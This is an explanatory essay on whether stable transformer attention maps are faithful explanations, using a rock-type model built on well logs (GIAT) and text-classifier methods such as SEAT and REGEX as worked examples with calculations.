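# Attention stability and the trustworthiness of explanations in geoscience models

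## Well logs, attention maps and the meaning of a reliable explanation

An attention map shows the weights that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, gives to different parts of its input when it makes a prediction. Some researchers who build transformers for Earth science publish these maps as explanations of their models' predictions. A few also add a little noise to the input, find that the map hardly changes, and conclude that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. Li, Yang and Li (2026) make this argument in *GIAT* about a transformer that identifies rock types from measurements taken down a borehole. The inference is disputable, and a geologist who accepts it too easily may act on a prediction that should have been checked.

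### Reading rock type from a borehole

Drilling brings up mostly crushed rock, and intact cores are slow and expensive to cut. Geologists therefore infer much of a well's lithology, the rock type at each depth, from well logs, which are series of physical measurements that instruments record as they move along the hole. GIAT takes five of these logs as input.

The gamma-ray curve records natural radioactivity from uranium, thorium and potassium. Clay-rich rocks usually contain more of these elements, so a high reading suggests shale, a layered mudstone. The Kansas Geological Survey, in *The Gamma Ray Log*, puts a typical shale of the American Midcontinent at about 100 API units, the industry's standard scale. A table from the University of Leeds gives 10 to 30 units for sandstone and 5 to 10 for limestone. These ranges are too close to tell sandstone from limestone with confidence.

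The other four curves help with that. A density tool sends gamma rays into the rock and counts how many reach its detectors. The Kansas Geological Survey's *Nuclear Logging* lists densities of 2.65 grams per cubic centimetre for quartz, the main mineral of most sandstones, and 2.71 for calcite, the mineral of limestone. The photoelectric curve depends on the atomic numbers of the elements present and separates the two minerals far better, with values of 1.81 barns per electron for quartz and 5.08 for calcite. Neutron tools respond to hydrogen, which in clean rock is mostly in the fluid between the grains. The sonic curve gives the time sound takes to travel one foot, which is 55.5 microseconds in quartz and 189 in water, according to the Kansas Geological Survey's *Geophysical Log Analysis of the Dakota Aquifer*.

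A sandstone with water filling a fifth of its volume has a density of 0.8 × 2.65 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 2.32 g/cm³ and a sonic time of about 82 microseconds per foot. Density alone can't identify the rock, because a limestone with 23% pore space has the same density. Analysts therefore plot the density and neutron curves together, both converted to the porosity that a limestone would need to give the same reading. The two curves coincide in limestone, but in this sandstone the density curve would be at 23% and the neutron curve near 17%. A gap in that direction usually indicates sandstone, as the Kansas Geological Survey's *Density and Neutron Log Overlay* (2003) explains.

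But gas in the pores opens the same gap. In the Kansas Geological Survey's *Example from Central Kansas* (2003), the photoelectric curve was needed to show that the gap in one sandstone came from silica, not gas. The logs still could not separate quartz sand from chert, a hard rock also made of silica. To tell them apart, an analyst needs rock fragments or experience of the same beds elsewhere.

Well logs are noisy for several reasons. Radioactive decay is random, so a gamma-ray detector gives a fluctuating count even when it stands still beside one bed. Tools smooth the count by totalling it over a second or two, according to *Gamma Ray Log Basics*. For one commercial tool, the IODP's *Measurement performance specification of the adnVISION* gives a density accuracy of ±0.015 g/cm³, a quarter of the difference between quartz and calcite. Where the wall of the hole has caved in, a density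 reading can be useless. Beds thinner than two or three feet blur into their neighbours. *WLFM* (Qi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that curves are often missing and that their distributions differ from well to well.

The labels are uncertain too. In 2020, FORCE, a Norwegian petroleum-industry forum, ran a rock-type competition in which 148 teams submitted predictions. It scored the finalists on ten blind wells, which are boreholes kept out of training, and no team got much above 80%. The geologist Peter Bormann suspected that the labels and logs limited the scores as much as the models did, since cores over-represent sands, and rock fragments don't give an exact depth. Qi and colleagues report 78% for their best model, which they first trained on unlabelled logs from up to 1,200 wells, and 65% for a plain transformer. Scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, but a geologist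 would still need to check the predictions in both cases.

Some errors are also more serious than others. FORCE's scoring penalised confusing shale with marl, a lime-rich mudstone, much less than confusing shale with anhydrite. On a rig, how serious an error is depends on the decision being made. The US offshore rule reproduced by FindLaw (2025) requires the cement around production casing, the steel pipe that lines the deepest part of a well, to reach at least 500 feet above the uppermost zone containing oil or gas. Suppose the known reservoir lies at 10,000 feet and a gas-bearing sandstone rich in feldspar lies at 9,000. Feldspar contains potassium, so the gamma-ray reading is high, and according to *Radioactive Sandstone Basics* analysts have often mistaken such sands for shale on a first look. If a model makes that mistake and nobody catches it, the engineer plans cement up to 9,500 feet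 when the rule calls for 8,500. The gas could then travel up the outside of the pipe, and the company would overlook gas it might have sold. Other evidence, such as gas in the drilling mud, would often expose the error, but in a case like this an engineer might ask why the model chose "shale".

### From self-attention to an attention map

For a transformer, part of the answer to that question, if there is one, lies in self-attention, the step that combines information from different depths. Its standard formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, is easiest to read from the inside out.

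The model first turns the readings at each depth into a vector, a list of numbers. It multiplies that vector by three matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value for each depth. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into tables with one row per depth. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of depths, which is large when the query of one depth lines up with the key of the other. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1 in each row. Multiplying these weights by V gives each depth a new vector, a weighted average of the values at all depths.

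Suppose there are three depths, A, B and C, with d = 4, and the dot products of A's query with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These are 67%, 24% and 9% of their sum, so the new vector for A combines the values of A, B and C in those proportions.

A researcher draws an attention map by colouring in the weights. A stretch of log with 100 depths gives a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, and a bright cell marks a pair of depths with a large weight. Each weight is only the share of one vector in an average. It doesn't establish why the model made a prediction, though a geologist who sees a bright cell linking a sandstone prediction to a bed five metres higher will probably conclude that the model predicted sandstone because of that bed. Most transformers also compute attention in several layers, with several sets of weights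 in each, so the researcher has to choose which weights to draw or else average them. Where the positions are depths, as in GIAT, the map also cannot show which of the five curves mattered, which is what the engineer with the radioactive sandstone would want to know.

### Stability, faithfulness, plausibility and trustworthiness

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions of the qualities of an explanation and finds that researchers use the terms inconsistently. What one paper calls "robustness", another calls "stability" or even "fidelity". The GIAT paper, for example, reports the steadiness of the model's maps under noise as "interpretation faithfulness".

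Stability is how little an explanation changes under a small perturbation, which is a deliberate change made to test its effects. Subhash and colleagues argue that users want stability because people assume an explanation for one input also holds for inputs that look the same to them. Some instability comes from the model, whose output may change sharply between similar inputs, but an explanation can also change faster than the model's output.

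Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. An unfaithful explanation leads users to wrong inferences about the model, even if the explanation is stable. Plausibility is agreement with what a human expert expects to see, so judging it requires an expert but not access to the model. Trustworthiness is harder to define, and no formula captures it. Here it means how far a person is justified in relying on an explanation for a particular decision. The decision matters because needs differ. In an example from Subhash and colleagues, a scientist looking for discoveries can tolerate some false leads in an explanation, but a loan applicant who acts on a false lead has wasted the effort.

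An attention map can easily be stable and plausible without being faithful. Suppose a model labels the rock at 2,000 metres as sandstone, and its map is brightest at a clean sandstone bed five metres higher, which a geologist would find plausible. The map is also stable, because it stays the same when a tester adds small random errors to the logs. But it is unfaithful. When the tester replaces the upper bed's readings with shale readings, the label at 2,000 metres does not change, while doing the same to the readings at 2,000 metres changes the label to shale. The model evidently relied on the local readings, which can reach the output through a bypass, found in nearly all transformers, that carries each depth's own vector around the attention step.

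The same label could instead come with a map that is brightest at a caved-in shale twelve metres below, where the density readings are worthless. No geologist would identify a sandstone from those readings. Yet when the tester replaces them with ordinary shale readings, the label changes to limestone, while changes elsewhere have little effect on it. In the training wells, this sandstone happened to lie above a shale that caved during drilling, and the model learned to use the damage as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. Geologists do use neighbouring beds as evidence, but how badly a hole caves depends partly on how the crew drilled it. This map is faithful to the model but implausible to a geologist. It is also the more useful of the two maps, because a geologist who sees it learns that the label may be wrong in the next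 well, where the shale might not cave.

### Measuring how far two maps agree

A noise test measures how similar the attention maps are before and after noise is added. Three similarity measures are common. The examples below compare a single row of four attention weights (0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10) with three altered versions.

| Altered row | Weights | PCC | SSIM | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly shifted | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
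| Flattened | 0.375, 0.275, 0.175, 0.175 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.022 |
| Reversed | 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0.285 |

The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. For the shifted row, the covariance is 0.0225 and the standard deviations are 0.166 and 0.150, so the PCC is 0.90.

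Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. It compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures within small windows, then averages the results over the windows. Identical pictures score 1. If we treat the four weights as one window and leave out the small constants that prevent division by zero, SSIM reduces to twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances, because the average weight is 0.25 in every row. For the flattened row that is 0.0275/0.0344, or 0.80. The PCC of the same row is 1.00, because flattening keeps the pattern and halves the contrast, and contrast doesn't affect correlation. A model whose attention blurs under noise could therefore keep a high PCC.

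Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) treats each row as a probability distribution and measures how much the two differ, so low values mean agreement. It averages the two rows into a midpoint, measures how far each row diverges from that midpoint, and averages the two results. For the shifted row, the midpoint is 0.45, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10, and both divergences are about 0.009, so the JSD is also about 0.009. The maximum JSD is 1 with base-2 logarithms, which are used here, and about 0.69 with natural logarithms, which some papers use.

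GIAT's noise test uses PCC and SSIM. Both take only two maps as input, so neither uses the model's prediction.

### The two positions

GIAT, like other defenses of stable attention, argues that noise too small to matter geologically should not change an explanation, and that geologists can rely on a map that stays stable because geological knowledge guides it. Critics reply that a map's stability doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model's computation, since a map that never changed at all would pass every noise test. The two sides disagree about whether attention weights show what a model used in the first place. They also disagree about how stable an explanation of the Earth should be, since real rock can change abruptly within a foot and a small change in a reading is sometimes the whole signal. Finally, they disagree about whether deliberately stabilizing a model's attention makes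 the model more accurate or only makes its maps look better.

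## GIAT, a rock-type model with stable attention

Li, Yang and Li published GIAT, short for Geologically-Informed Attention Transformer, in March 2026. They argue that geologists can't see how ordinary transformers arrive at a label from well logs, and that no geological knowledge guides what these models attend to. They therefore built that knowledge into GIAT's attention step. They report that GIAT identifies rock types more accurately than the models they compared it with, that its predictions make geological sense as a sequence, and that it has "exceptional interpretation faithfulness under input perturbations". They credit all three results to a single matrix that pushes attention towards depths with similar rock.

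### How GIAT builds the bias matrix

The geological knowledge comes from wells in which geologists have already labelled the rock at each depth. Li, Yang and Li use a technique called Category-Wise Sequence Correlation to learn filters for each rock class from these wells. A filter is a short template that slides along the logs and responds strongly where the nearby readings resemble the pattern typical of its class. For instance, a mudstone filter might respond strongly where the gamma-ray curve stays high for several metres, but only weakly to a single high reading.

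For each depth u, GIAT collects the filters' responses into a vector, g(u). It then compares every pair of depths, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

S(u, v) = g(u)·g(v) / (‖g(u)‖ ‖g(v)‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Suppose there are only three filters, for sandstone, mudstone and limestone. One depth gives responses of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, and another gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4. Both look mostly like sandstone, and their similarity is 0.99. A third depth, with responses of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, looks like mudstone, and its similarity to the first is 0.37. Computing S requires no labels for the well under study, so GIAT can do it in a blind well from the logs alone.

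GIAT turns S into an attention bias matrix, M, and adds it to the attention scores before softmax converts them to weights. The standard formula becomes softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V. Because softmax is exponential, adding a number m to a depth's score multiplies that depth's share, before rescaling, by e to the power m. The effect of M therefore depends heavily on its scale. If M were equal to S in the example above, it would increase the first depth's attention to the second relative to the third by a factor of about 1.9, in addition to any preference the transformer had learned. If M were four times S, the factor would be about 12.

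This design also affects the look of the attention map. Depths within one bed tend to have similar responses, so M adds a bright square on the map's diagonal for each bed, and a bright patch off the diagonal wherever the same kind of rock recurs higher or lower in the well. A geologist would recognise this pattern as bedding. The pattern would appear even if the transformer's own scores were all zero, because softmax would then be applied to M alone.

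GIAT's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is cross-entropy alone. For each depth, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct rock, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693. The attention map affects the loss only through the prediction, so two models with the same probabilities and completely different maps would have the same loss. Training therefore doesn't directly reward faithful maps, although Li, Yang and Li also write of fidelity constraints. The stability of GIAT's attention comes from its design, mainly from M.

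### Accuracy in two blind wells

Li, Yang and Li tested GIAT on wells from Kansas and the Daqing area of north-eastern China, with one blind well in each. They compared it with several other models, including a plain transformer.

| | Kansas, GIAT | Kansas, plain transformer | Daqing, GIAT | Daqing, plain transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 83.8% | 95.4% | 81.5% |
| PCC of maps before and after noise | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

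GIAT mislabelled about a third as many depths as the plain transformer in Kansas and about a quarter as many in Daqing.

The paper also reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a model to measure how much that part contributes. Without M, its geological guidance, GIAT's accuracy falls from 94.7% to 83.8% in Kansas and from 95.4% to 81.5% in Daqing, losses of 10.9 and 13.9 percentage points. The lower scores exactly match the plain transformer's, as expected, because GIAT without M is a plain transformer. The ablation therefore repeats the comparison with the plain transformer and adds no new evidence about accuracy. It shows that adding M helped in these two wells, but control experiments would be needed to determine whether M helped because of its geological content or because almost any matrix that steadied attention would have done so.

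One blind well per area is also weak evidence that the gain will carry over to the next well. In *Geological information-driven deep learning for lithology identification from well logs*, Chen, Wang and Liu (2025) tested a different neural network on two wells in the same part of China. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.966 in one and 0.885 in the other. (F1 combines the share of a model's identifications of a rock that are correct with the share of that rock it finds.) If they had tested only on the first well, they would not have seen the drop.

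The second well had more thin beds and a different mix of rocks. Shale made up about 72% of the training data and 80% of that well, so a model that labelled every depth "shale" would have been right 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues' four comparison models identified none of the well's siltstone samples, while their own model identified nearly half. An accuracy figure for the whole well can hide a failure like that. Having many samples doesn't make the figure much more reliable either. These logs had a reading every 0.125 metres, so a bed two metres thick supplies 16 labels, and a model will often get most of them right or most of them wrong together.

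GIAT's Kansas result is hard to compare with others because Li, Yang and Li do not say which Kansas data they used. *Facies Classification with Copula Entropy* (2025) uses a well-known set from the Council Grove gas reservoir, with 3,232 samples from eight wells and nine rock classes that geologists assigned from cores. But that set includes a resistivity curve and no sonic curve, while GIAT takes sonic and no resistivity. In a 2016 contest that also used public Kansas wells, forty teams trained models on nine wells and predicted the rock in two others. The winners reached an F1 score of 0.64, according to Agile Scientific's *No secret codes*. GIAT's 94.7% is much higher, and some of the difference may well be real progress. Some of it could equally come from fewer rock classes, better curves or an easier well, and nobody can tell how much without knowing the data.

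One of GIAT's Kansas examples has a stated depth of 4,565 metres, yet the deepest Kansas well in World Oil's *U.S. drilling true vertical depth records* (2003) reached 11,300 feet, or 3,444 metres. GIAT's figure is probably in feet. The unit doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but it matters to anyone who reads distances off an attention map, since a link that seems to span ten metres of rock would span only about three.

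### What the noise test measured

In the noise test, GIAT's maps kept most of their pattern, with a PCC of 0.85 in Kansas and 0.88 in Daqing. The plain transformer's maps changed much more, with PCCs of 0.58 and 0.54.

These stability measurements show that GIAT's attention is clearly steadier than the plain transformer's on the paper's own test. They don't show whether the attention maps are faithful, because Li, Yang and Li never remove the depths that a map marks as important to see whether the prediction changes.

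The paper also does not give the noise level. Without it, a PCC of 0.88 can't be properly interpreted, because any model's maps will correlate almost perfectly if the noise is weak enough. The comparison between the two models is still useful if both received the same noise. But a geologist would want to know whether the noise was similar to the ordinary error of a density tool, much smaller, or as large as the error in a badly damaged stretch of hole.

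Before GIAT, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also called stable attention faithful. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* formally defines faithful attention for transformers that classify images. These models divide an image into patches and give each patch an attention score. By this definition, attention is faithful if, for every change to the image up to a chosen size, the k patches with the highest scores stay mostly the same and the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels stay nearly the same. They included the condition on probabilities because keeping the same top patches doesn't guarantee it. For example, the scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2) rank four patches in the same order but could lead to different predictions.

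GIAT's test is looser than this definition. It uses samples of noise, whereas the definition covers every change up to the chosen size, and it has no counterpart to the second condition. The definition itself also has a gap. Hu and colleagues describe faithfulness as stability plus completeness, meaning that an explanation covers everything relevant to the prediction. Their definition addresses only stability because they assume self-attention is already complete, but critics of attention maps dispute this. Hu and colleagues also say that an explanation should respond when important patches change, but neither of their two formal conditions checks for that.

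Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments and broadly confirmed that the method makes explanations steadier under attack. But they objected to the definition, which they said "seems to emphasize stability alone". They also covered pixels in order of their supposed importance and recorded how the model's accuracy changed, a kind of check GIAT's evaluation lacks.

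### How a large bias can steady a map

A calculation with invented numbers shows how M could produce a high PCC. Suppose one depth attends to three others, A, B and C, and the transformer's learned scores for them, QKᵀ/√d, are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. Noise in the logs changes these scores to 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3, so A scores slightly higher than B before the noise and lower than B after it. Now suppose M adds the same bias to A's score before and after the noise and leaves the other scores alone, as it might if A's rock matched the filters' pattern best.

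| Bias M for A, B, C | Weights before noise | Weights after noise | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.441, 0.361, 0.198 | 0.295, 0.486, 0.219 | 0.46 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.682, 0.205, 0.113 | 0.532, 0.323, 0.145 | 0.95 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.977, 0.015, 0.008 | 0.958, 0.029, 0.013 | 1.00 |

Without the bias, the two rows correlate at only 0.46. With a bias of 4, they correlate at 1.00 to two decimal places, although the learned scores changed by the same amounts. A bias of 1, about the size of the learned scores, raises the correlation to 0.95, so M can make a map look stable without being much larger than the learned scores.

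The logarithm of the ratio between two weights is the difference between their total scores, and the stability comes from the bias's constant contribution to that difference. In the last row of the table, the difference between A and B is 4.2 before the noise, with 0.2 from the transformer's learned preference and 4 from the bias. After the noise it is 3.5, with −0.5 from the learned preference and 4 from the bias. A reader of the map could not tell that the learned preference has reversed.

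The missing noise level matters because the correlation depends on it. If the noise in the same example had moved the scores only half as far, to 0.8, 0.95 and 0.25, the row without any bias would have had a correlation of 0.83, close to GIAT's score in Kansas.

The calculation treats M as free of noise, but GIAT computes M from the logs, so noise in the logs disturbs M too. It probably disturbs M less than it disturbs the learned scores, because a filter that averages over 25 readings cuts the typical size of independent errors to a fifth, and cosine similarity doesn't change when all the responses at a depth grow or shrink in proportion. It is unclear how far GIAT's own PCC depends on this effect. Li, Yang and Li could answer much of this question by reporting how large M is relative to the learned scores and how much each changes under noise.

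### What the map tells a geologist

Li, Yang and Li could fairly reply that M is part of the model. The weights in the map are the ones GIAT uses to combine information from different depths, not a smoother set drawn afterwards for the geologist. On this view, the map shows each weight correctly whether it comes mostly from M or mostly from the learned scores.

That reply is right as far as it goes, and steadier attention can prevent errors. We can extend the example by counting A's value as 1 in favour of sandstone, B's as 1 in favour of mudstone, and C's as 0. Without a bias, the combined evidence favours sandstone by 0.08 before the noise and mudstone by 0.19 after it, so a little noise changes the answer. With a bias of 4, the evidence favours sandstone by 0.96 before the noise and 0.93 after it. If A is the right depth to consult, M has prevented a mistake. This is a plausible explanation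 of how GIAT could be both steadier and more accurate.

But the reply covers only one step of the computation. The weights don't show what each depth's value contained, or how much the average mattered beside the depth's own readings. The reply also leaves out what a geologist learns about the rock from a bright cell that M produced. Such a cell means that two depths resemble each other according to filters that Li, Yang and Li trained on other wells. This resemblance is worth knowing about, like a visual match between two stretches of log on a chart, but it comes from the filters, and GIAT had it before the transformer learned anything. A geologist who takes the map for a discovery by the transformer, and then counts its agreement with the bedding as support for the label, is partly counting the filters' output twice.

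The feldspar-rich sandstone from the drilling example is a hard case for a map like this, because its high gamma-ray readings could distort the filter responses as easily as they mislead analysts. Suppose its responses are 0.5 for sandstone, 0.8 for mudstone and 0.2 for limestone. Its similarity to the mudstone depth in the earlier illustration is then 0.91, against 0.72 for the first sandstone depth. M would push its attention towards real mudstone beds, and the map would link rocks that look alike on the logs. Adding noise would barely change that link, because the potassium in the feldspar raises the gamma-ray reading every time the tool passes, so the engineer would see a stable map even though the rock was labelled wrongly.

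Since GIAT adds M to the learned scores before softmax, Li, Yang and Li could map the two separately and show them side by side, which would help more than a single map. A geologist could then see that the filters had linked the sandstone to mudstone, and check whether the transformer's own scores agreed. If those scores pointed to a clean sandstone instead, the geologist would have good reason to look at the density and photoelectric curves before planning the cement.

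## The case for stable attention

The case for stable attention starts with noise in the instruments. Because gamma-ray counts are random, two passes through the same hole give slightly different curves. If the expected count is N, about 32% of measurements miss it by more than the square root of N, according to *Nuclear Logging*. To halve the relative error, the crew must count four times as long.

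Weatherford's *Gamma Ray Tool* lists a sensitivity of about one count per second for each API unit for one commercial tool. At 20 feet per minute, a tool spends 1.5 seconds on each half-foot of hole and collects about 150 counts from a typical shale at 100 API units. The error is the square root of the count, about 12, which is 8% of the reading, or 8 API units. At 5 feet per minute, the error falls to 4%. Readings from repeated passes over the same rock often differ by several units.

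Suppose a model labels the feldspar-rich sandstone from the drilling example as shale on both passes. The first attention map is brightest at a mudstone bed higher up, and the second is brightest at the sand itself. The first map would lead the engineer to check whether the two beds are really alike, and the second to check the sand for potassium. Both passes measured the rock equally well, so the engineer has no reason to prefer either map. The choice of check then depends on the chance arrival of gamma rays, so the explanation can't guide a decision about cement.

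Both maps could be faithful if the model relied on the mudstone the first time and the sand the second. But then the model is using different evidence for the same rock, which is also a reason not to act on the label. So the argument from noise gives good reason to think that a useful explanation must be stable, but no reason to think that a stable explanation is faithful.

It also covers only changes smaller than the instrument's error. In the sandstone example from the first section, the density and neutron curves were about six porosity points apart. The IODP gives a density accuracy of ±0.015 g/cm³, which corresponds to 0.9 of a point. The neutron error is at most half a point, so the combined error is roughly one point. An attention map should stay stable under a change of that size, but it may change if the whole gap closes, because six points is the difference between sandstone and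 limestone. A noise test needs such a scale, and *GIAT* does not provide one.

### Several stories for one prediction

When attention maps change easily, a researcher can find one to suit almost any story. Someone who thinks the model follows the bedding can publish a pass on which it seemed to, while a sceptic can publish one on which it didn't. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that, without robustness, the same behaviour can have several interpretations, each potentially revealing something different. They expect robust interpretations to help researchers find the faithful ones.

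The main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". In an imaginary training set, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model produces the masculine form. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to a man, which would not. The researcher can't distinguish these explanations using sentences from the training set, but could with a sentence about a female doctor.

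The caving shale from the first section presents the same problem. It caved in every training well, so a bright attention map there could mean that the model uses either the shale or the damage to the hole. Adding noise the size of a tool's error would leave the map bright in both cases. To tell which the model uses, the geologist would need logs from a well where the same shale did not cave.

Lee and colleagues' test of robustness is much harder than adding a little noise, because it includes holding up on inputs unlike the training data. Stability under small noise can rule out explanations that depend on accidents of measurement, but it can't distinguish between the shale and damage explanations. Lee and colleagues accept that even reproducibility, their broader standard, is necessary but not sufficient, and they want explanations that also predict what a model will do in new conditions.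 Their position paper relies on reasoning and one earlier study to link robustness to faithfulness. Anyone who cites it in favour of stable explanations should mention that they judge attention to fail all three of their standards (falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power).

### Testing without a known answer

Stability can also be tested without knowing what a transformer really used, which nobody has a list of. The test needs only the model and a second, slightly altered set of inputs. Similarly, a technician can see that a balance is imprecise if it gives two weights for one rock, without knowing the rock's true weight. But a precise balance can still be wrong by the same amount every time, and a stable attention map can also be wrong, so the test is better at rejecting explanations than at approving them.

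Even the rejection assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Kurek and colleagues list this assumption, which comes from earlier work on faithfulness. If it is true, and two nearly identical logs get nearly identical predictions, their faithful explanations should be similar. Two very different attention maps would then mean that at least one was wrong.

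Some experimental evidence connects robustness with faithfulness. Li, He and colleagues (2023) introduced a training method called REGEX in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation*. One half of the method makes the model robust by finding the small change to the words' vectors that most alters the prediction, then training the model to react less to it. This half also penalises steep changes in the loss as the input varies. The other half ranks words by their estimated importance, masks the least important, and trains the model's attention to match the ranking.

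Li and colleagues then used two scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, to measure how strongly predictions depended on the words an explanation highlighted. Higher is better for both scores in their version. The results below are for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. Scaled attention multiplies attention weights by gradients, and DeepLift is another way to score words.

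| Training | Scaled attention, sufficiency | Scaled attention, comprehensiveness | DeepLift, sufficiency | DeepLift, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| REGEX | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| REGEX without robustness | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| REGEX without guidance | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Robustness training accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the scores fall to about the ordinary level or below, while removing the guidance lowers them much less. This is probably the best evidence that robust models are easier to explain faithfully.

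The REGEX results are weaker evidence for attention maps. On all three sets of Amazon reviews, the comprehensiveness of plain attention fell, in one case from 0.31 to 0.14. Sufficiency rose on those sets, but it also rose for words that the researchers highlighted at random. On one set the random score went from 0.16 to 0.52 and the attention score from 0.18 to 0.58, so most of the improvement had little to do with which words received high attention. REGEX also steadies the model's predictions rather than the map directly, so its results don't automatically apply to methods that steady the map in another way, as GIAT's bias matrix does.

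### SEAT, a formal definition of stable attention

The formal idea behind this line of work comes from *SEAT* (Stable and Explainable Attention), by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022). They showed that small changes in wording can reverse a text classifier's prediction. One model classified "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9% confidence, but classified "This movie is just plain terrible" as positive with 59.2% confidence. With SEAT, the model still classified the second sentence as negative, with 98.9% confidence.

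The attention in these models is simpler than GIAT's. An encoder turns each word t into a vector hₜ, and a single attention layer gives each word one weight wₜ. The prediction is y = σ(θ·Σwₜhₜ), where θ is a learned vector and σ converts the result into probabilities. The explanation for each text is therefore one row of weights rather than a grid.

SEAT replaces the ordinary weights, w, with new ones, w̃, that meet three conditions for every text x. D₁ and D₂ measure the difference between two predictions.

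- Closeness of prediction: D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) ≤ γ. The new weights change the prediction by at most γ.
- Similarity of explainability: Vₖ(w̃(x), w(x)) ≥ β. Here Vₖ is the share of the k highest-weighted words that the two sets of weights have in common. With k = 7, the value in the experiments, six shared words give 0.86.
- Stability: D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) ≤ α for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R. Any change to the new weights up to size R changes the prediction by at most α.

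Training combines these conditions into one quantity and looks for the weights that make its average over all texts as small as possible:

D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) + λ₂L(w, w̃) + λ₁ max D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ))

The maximum is over every δ up to size R, which makes this a min-max problem. In each round, the algorithm first holds w̃ fixed and searches for the δ that changes the prediction most, taking small steps and pulling δ back whenever its size exceeds R. Then it holds δ fixed and adjusts w̃ to reduce the total. Hu and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 1,000.

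L is a substitute for the overlap, Vₖ, which is a count. The overlap stays constant while the weights shift and then jumps when two words swap places, so it has no useful slope for training. L adds up the absolute differences between w and w̃ over the top k words of w, adds the same sum over the top k words of w̃, and divides the total by 2k. Suppose k is 2 and the ordinary weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. New weights of 0.50, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.05 share only one of the top two words, so the overlap is 0.5, and L is 0.040. If 0.01 moves from the third word to the second, the overlap jumps to 1 but L falls only to 0.035. The substitute worked well enough for the true overlap to reach 93% on SST and Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews. An average SST sentence has 19 words, so seven words chosen at random would overlap with the top seven by about 37%.

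Hu and colleagues tested SEAT on these two datasets and two others, for emotion and hate speech. They used three architectures: an RNN and a BiLSTM, which are older networks that read text in order, and BERT, a transformer. In the main test, they added slight noise to one word's vector. The results below are for BERT on SST. Lower sufficiency is better here, unlike in the REGEX table.

| Measure | Ordinary attention | SEAT |
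|---|---|---|
| Change in weights under noise (JSD) | 0.005 | 0.00000028 |
| Change in predictions under noise | 2.605 | 0.036 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.310 | 0.000 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| F1 | 0.912 | 0.907 |

The ordinary weights were already fairly steady at this noise level. With ten times as much noise, their JSD rose to 0.140, while SEAT's stayed near zero. The change in predictions is a total variation distance, which can't exceed 1 by the paper's formula, so the reported values must be on some other scale, though the ratio between them is still striking.

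With SEAT, F1 rose in seven of the main test's 12 combinations of dataset and architecture, fell in four and stayed the same in one. BERT's F1 fell in three of its four combinations, by at most 0.008. Hu and colleagues used F1 on the test texts to decide when to stop training, so such small differences mean little. Their conclusion that SEAT barely reduces accuracy is reasonable.

### What SEAT takes for granted

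SEAT's second condition treats overlap with ordinary attention as a measure of explainability. This is an odd standard, because Hu and colleagues wanted to replace ordinary attention, which they considered too unstable to be a faithful explanation. If ordinary attention highlights the wrong words, SEAT will consistently highlight mostly the same wrong words.

The overlap term also does much to stabilize the attention weights. In the ablation for BERT on SST, at the higher noise level, the overlap term alone reduced the JSD of the weights from 0.140 to 0.006, while the stability term alone reduced it only to 0.114. The stability term mainly stabilized predictions, which is all the third condition requires. Hu and colleagues explain that the overlap term passes on the explainability of ordinary attention, but ordinary attention was unstable, so it isn't obvious why staying close to it should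 help.

Stable predictions did not always bring stable attention weights, although the researchers had expected them to. One rival method they tested trains the model against damaging changes to the word vectors. For BERT on SST, this method cut the change in predictions from 2.605 to 0.055 but raised the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of the attention weights from 0.005 to 0.267.

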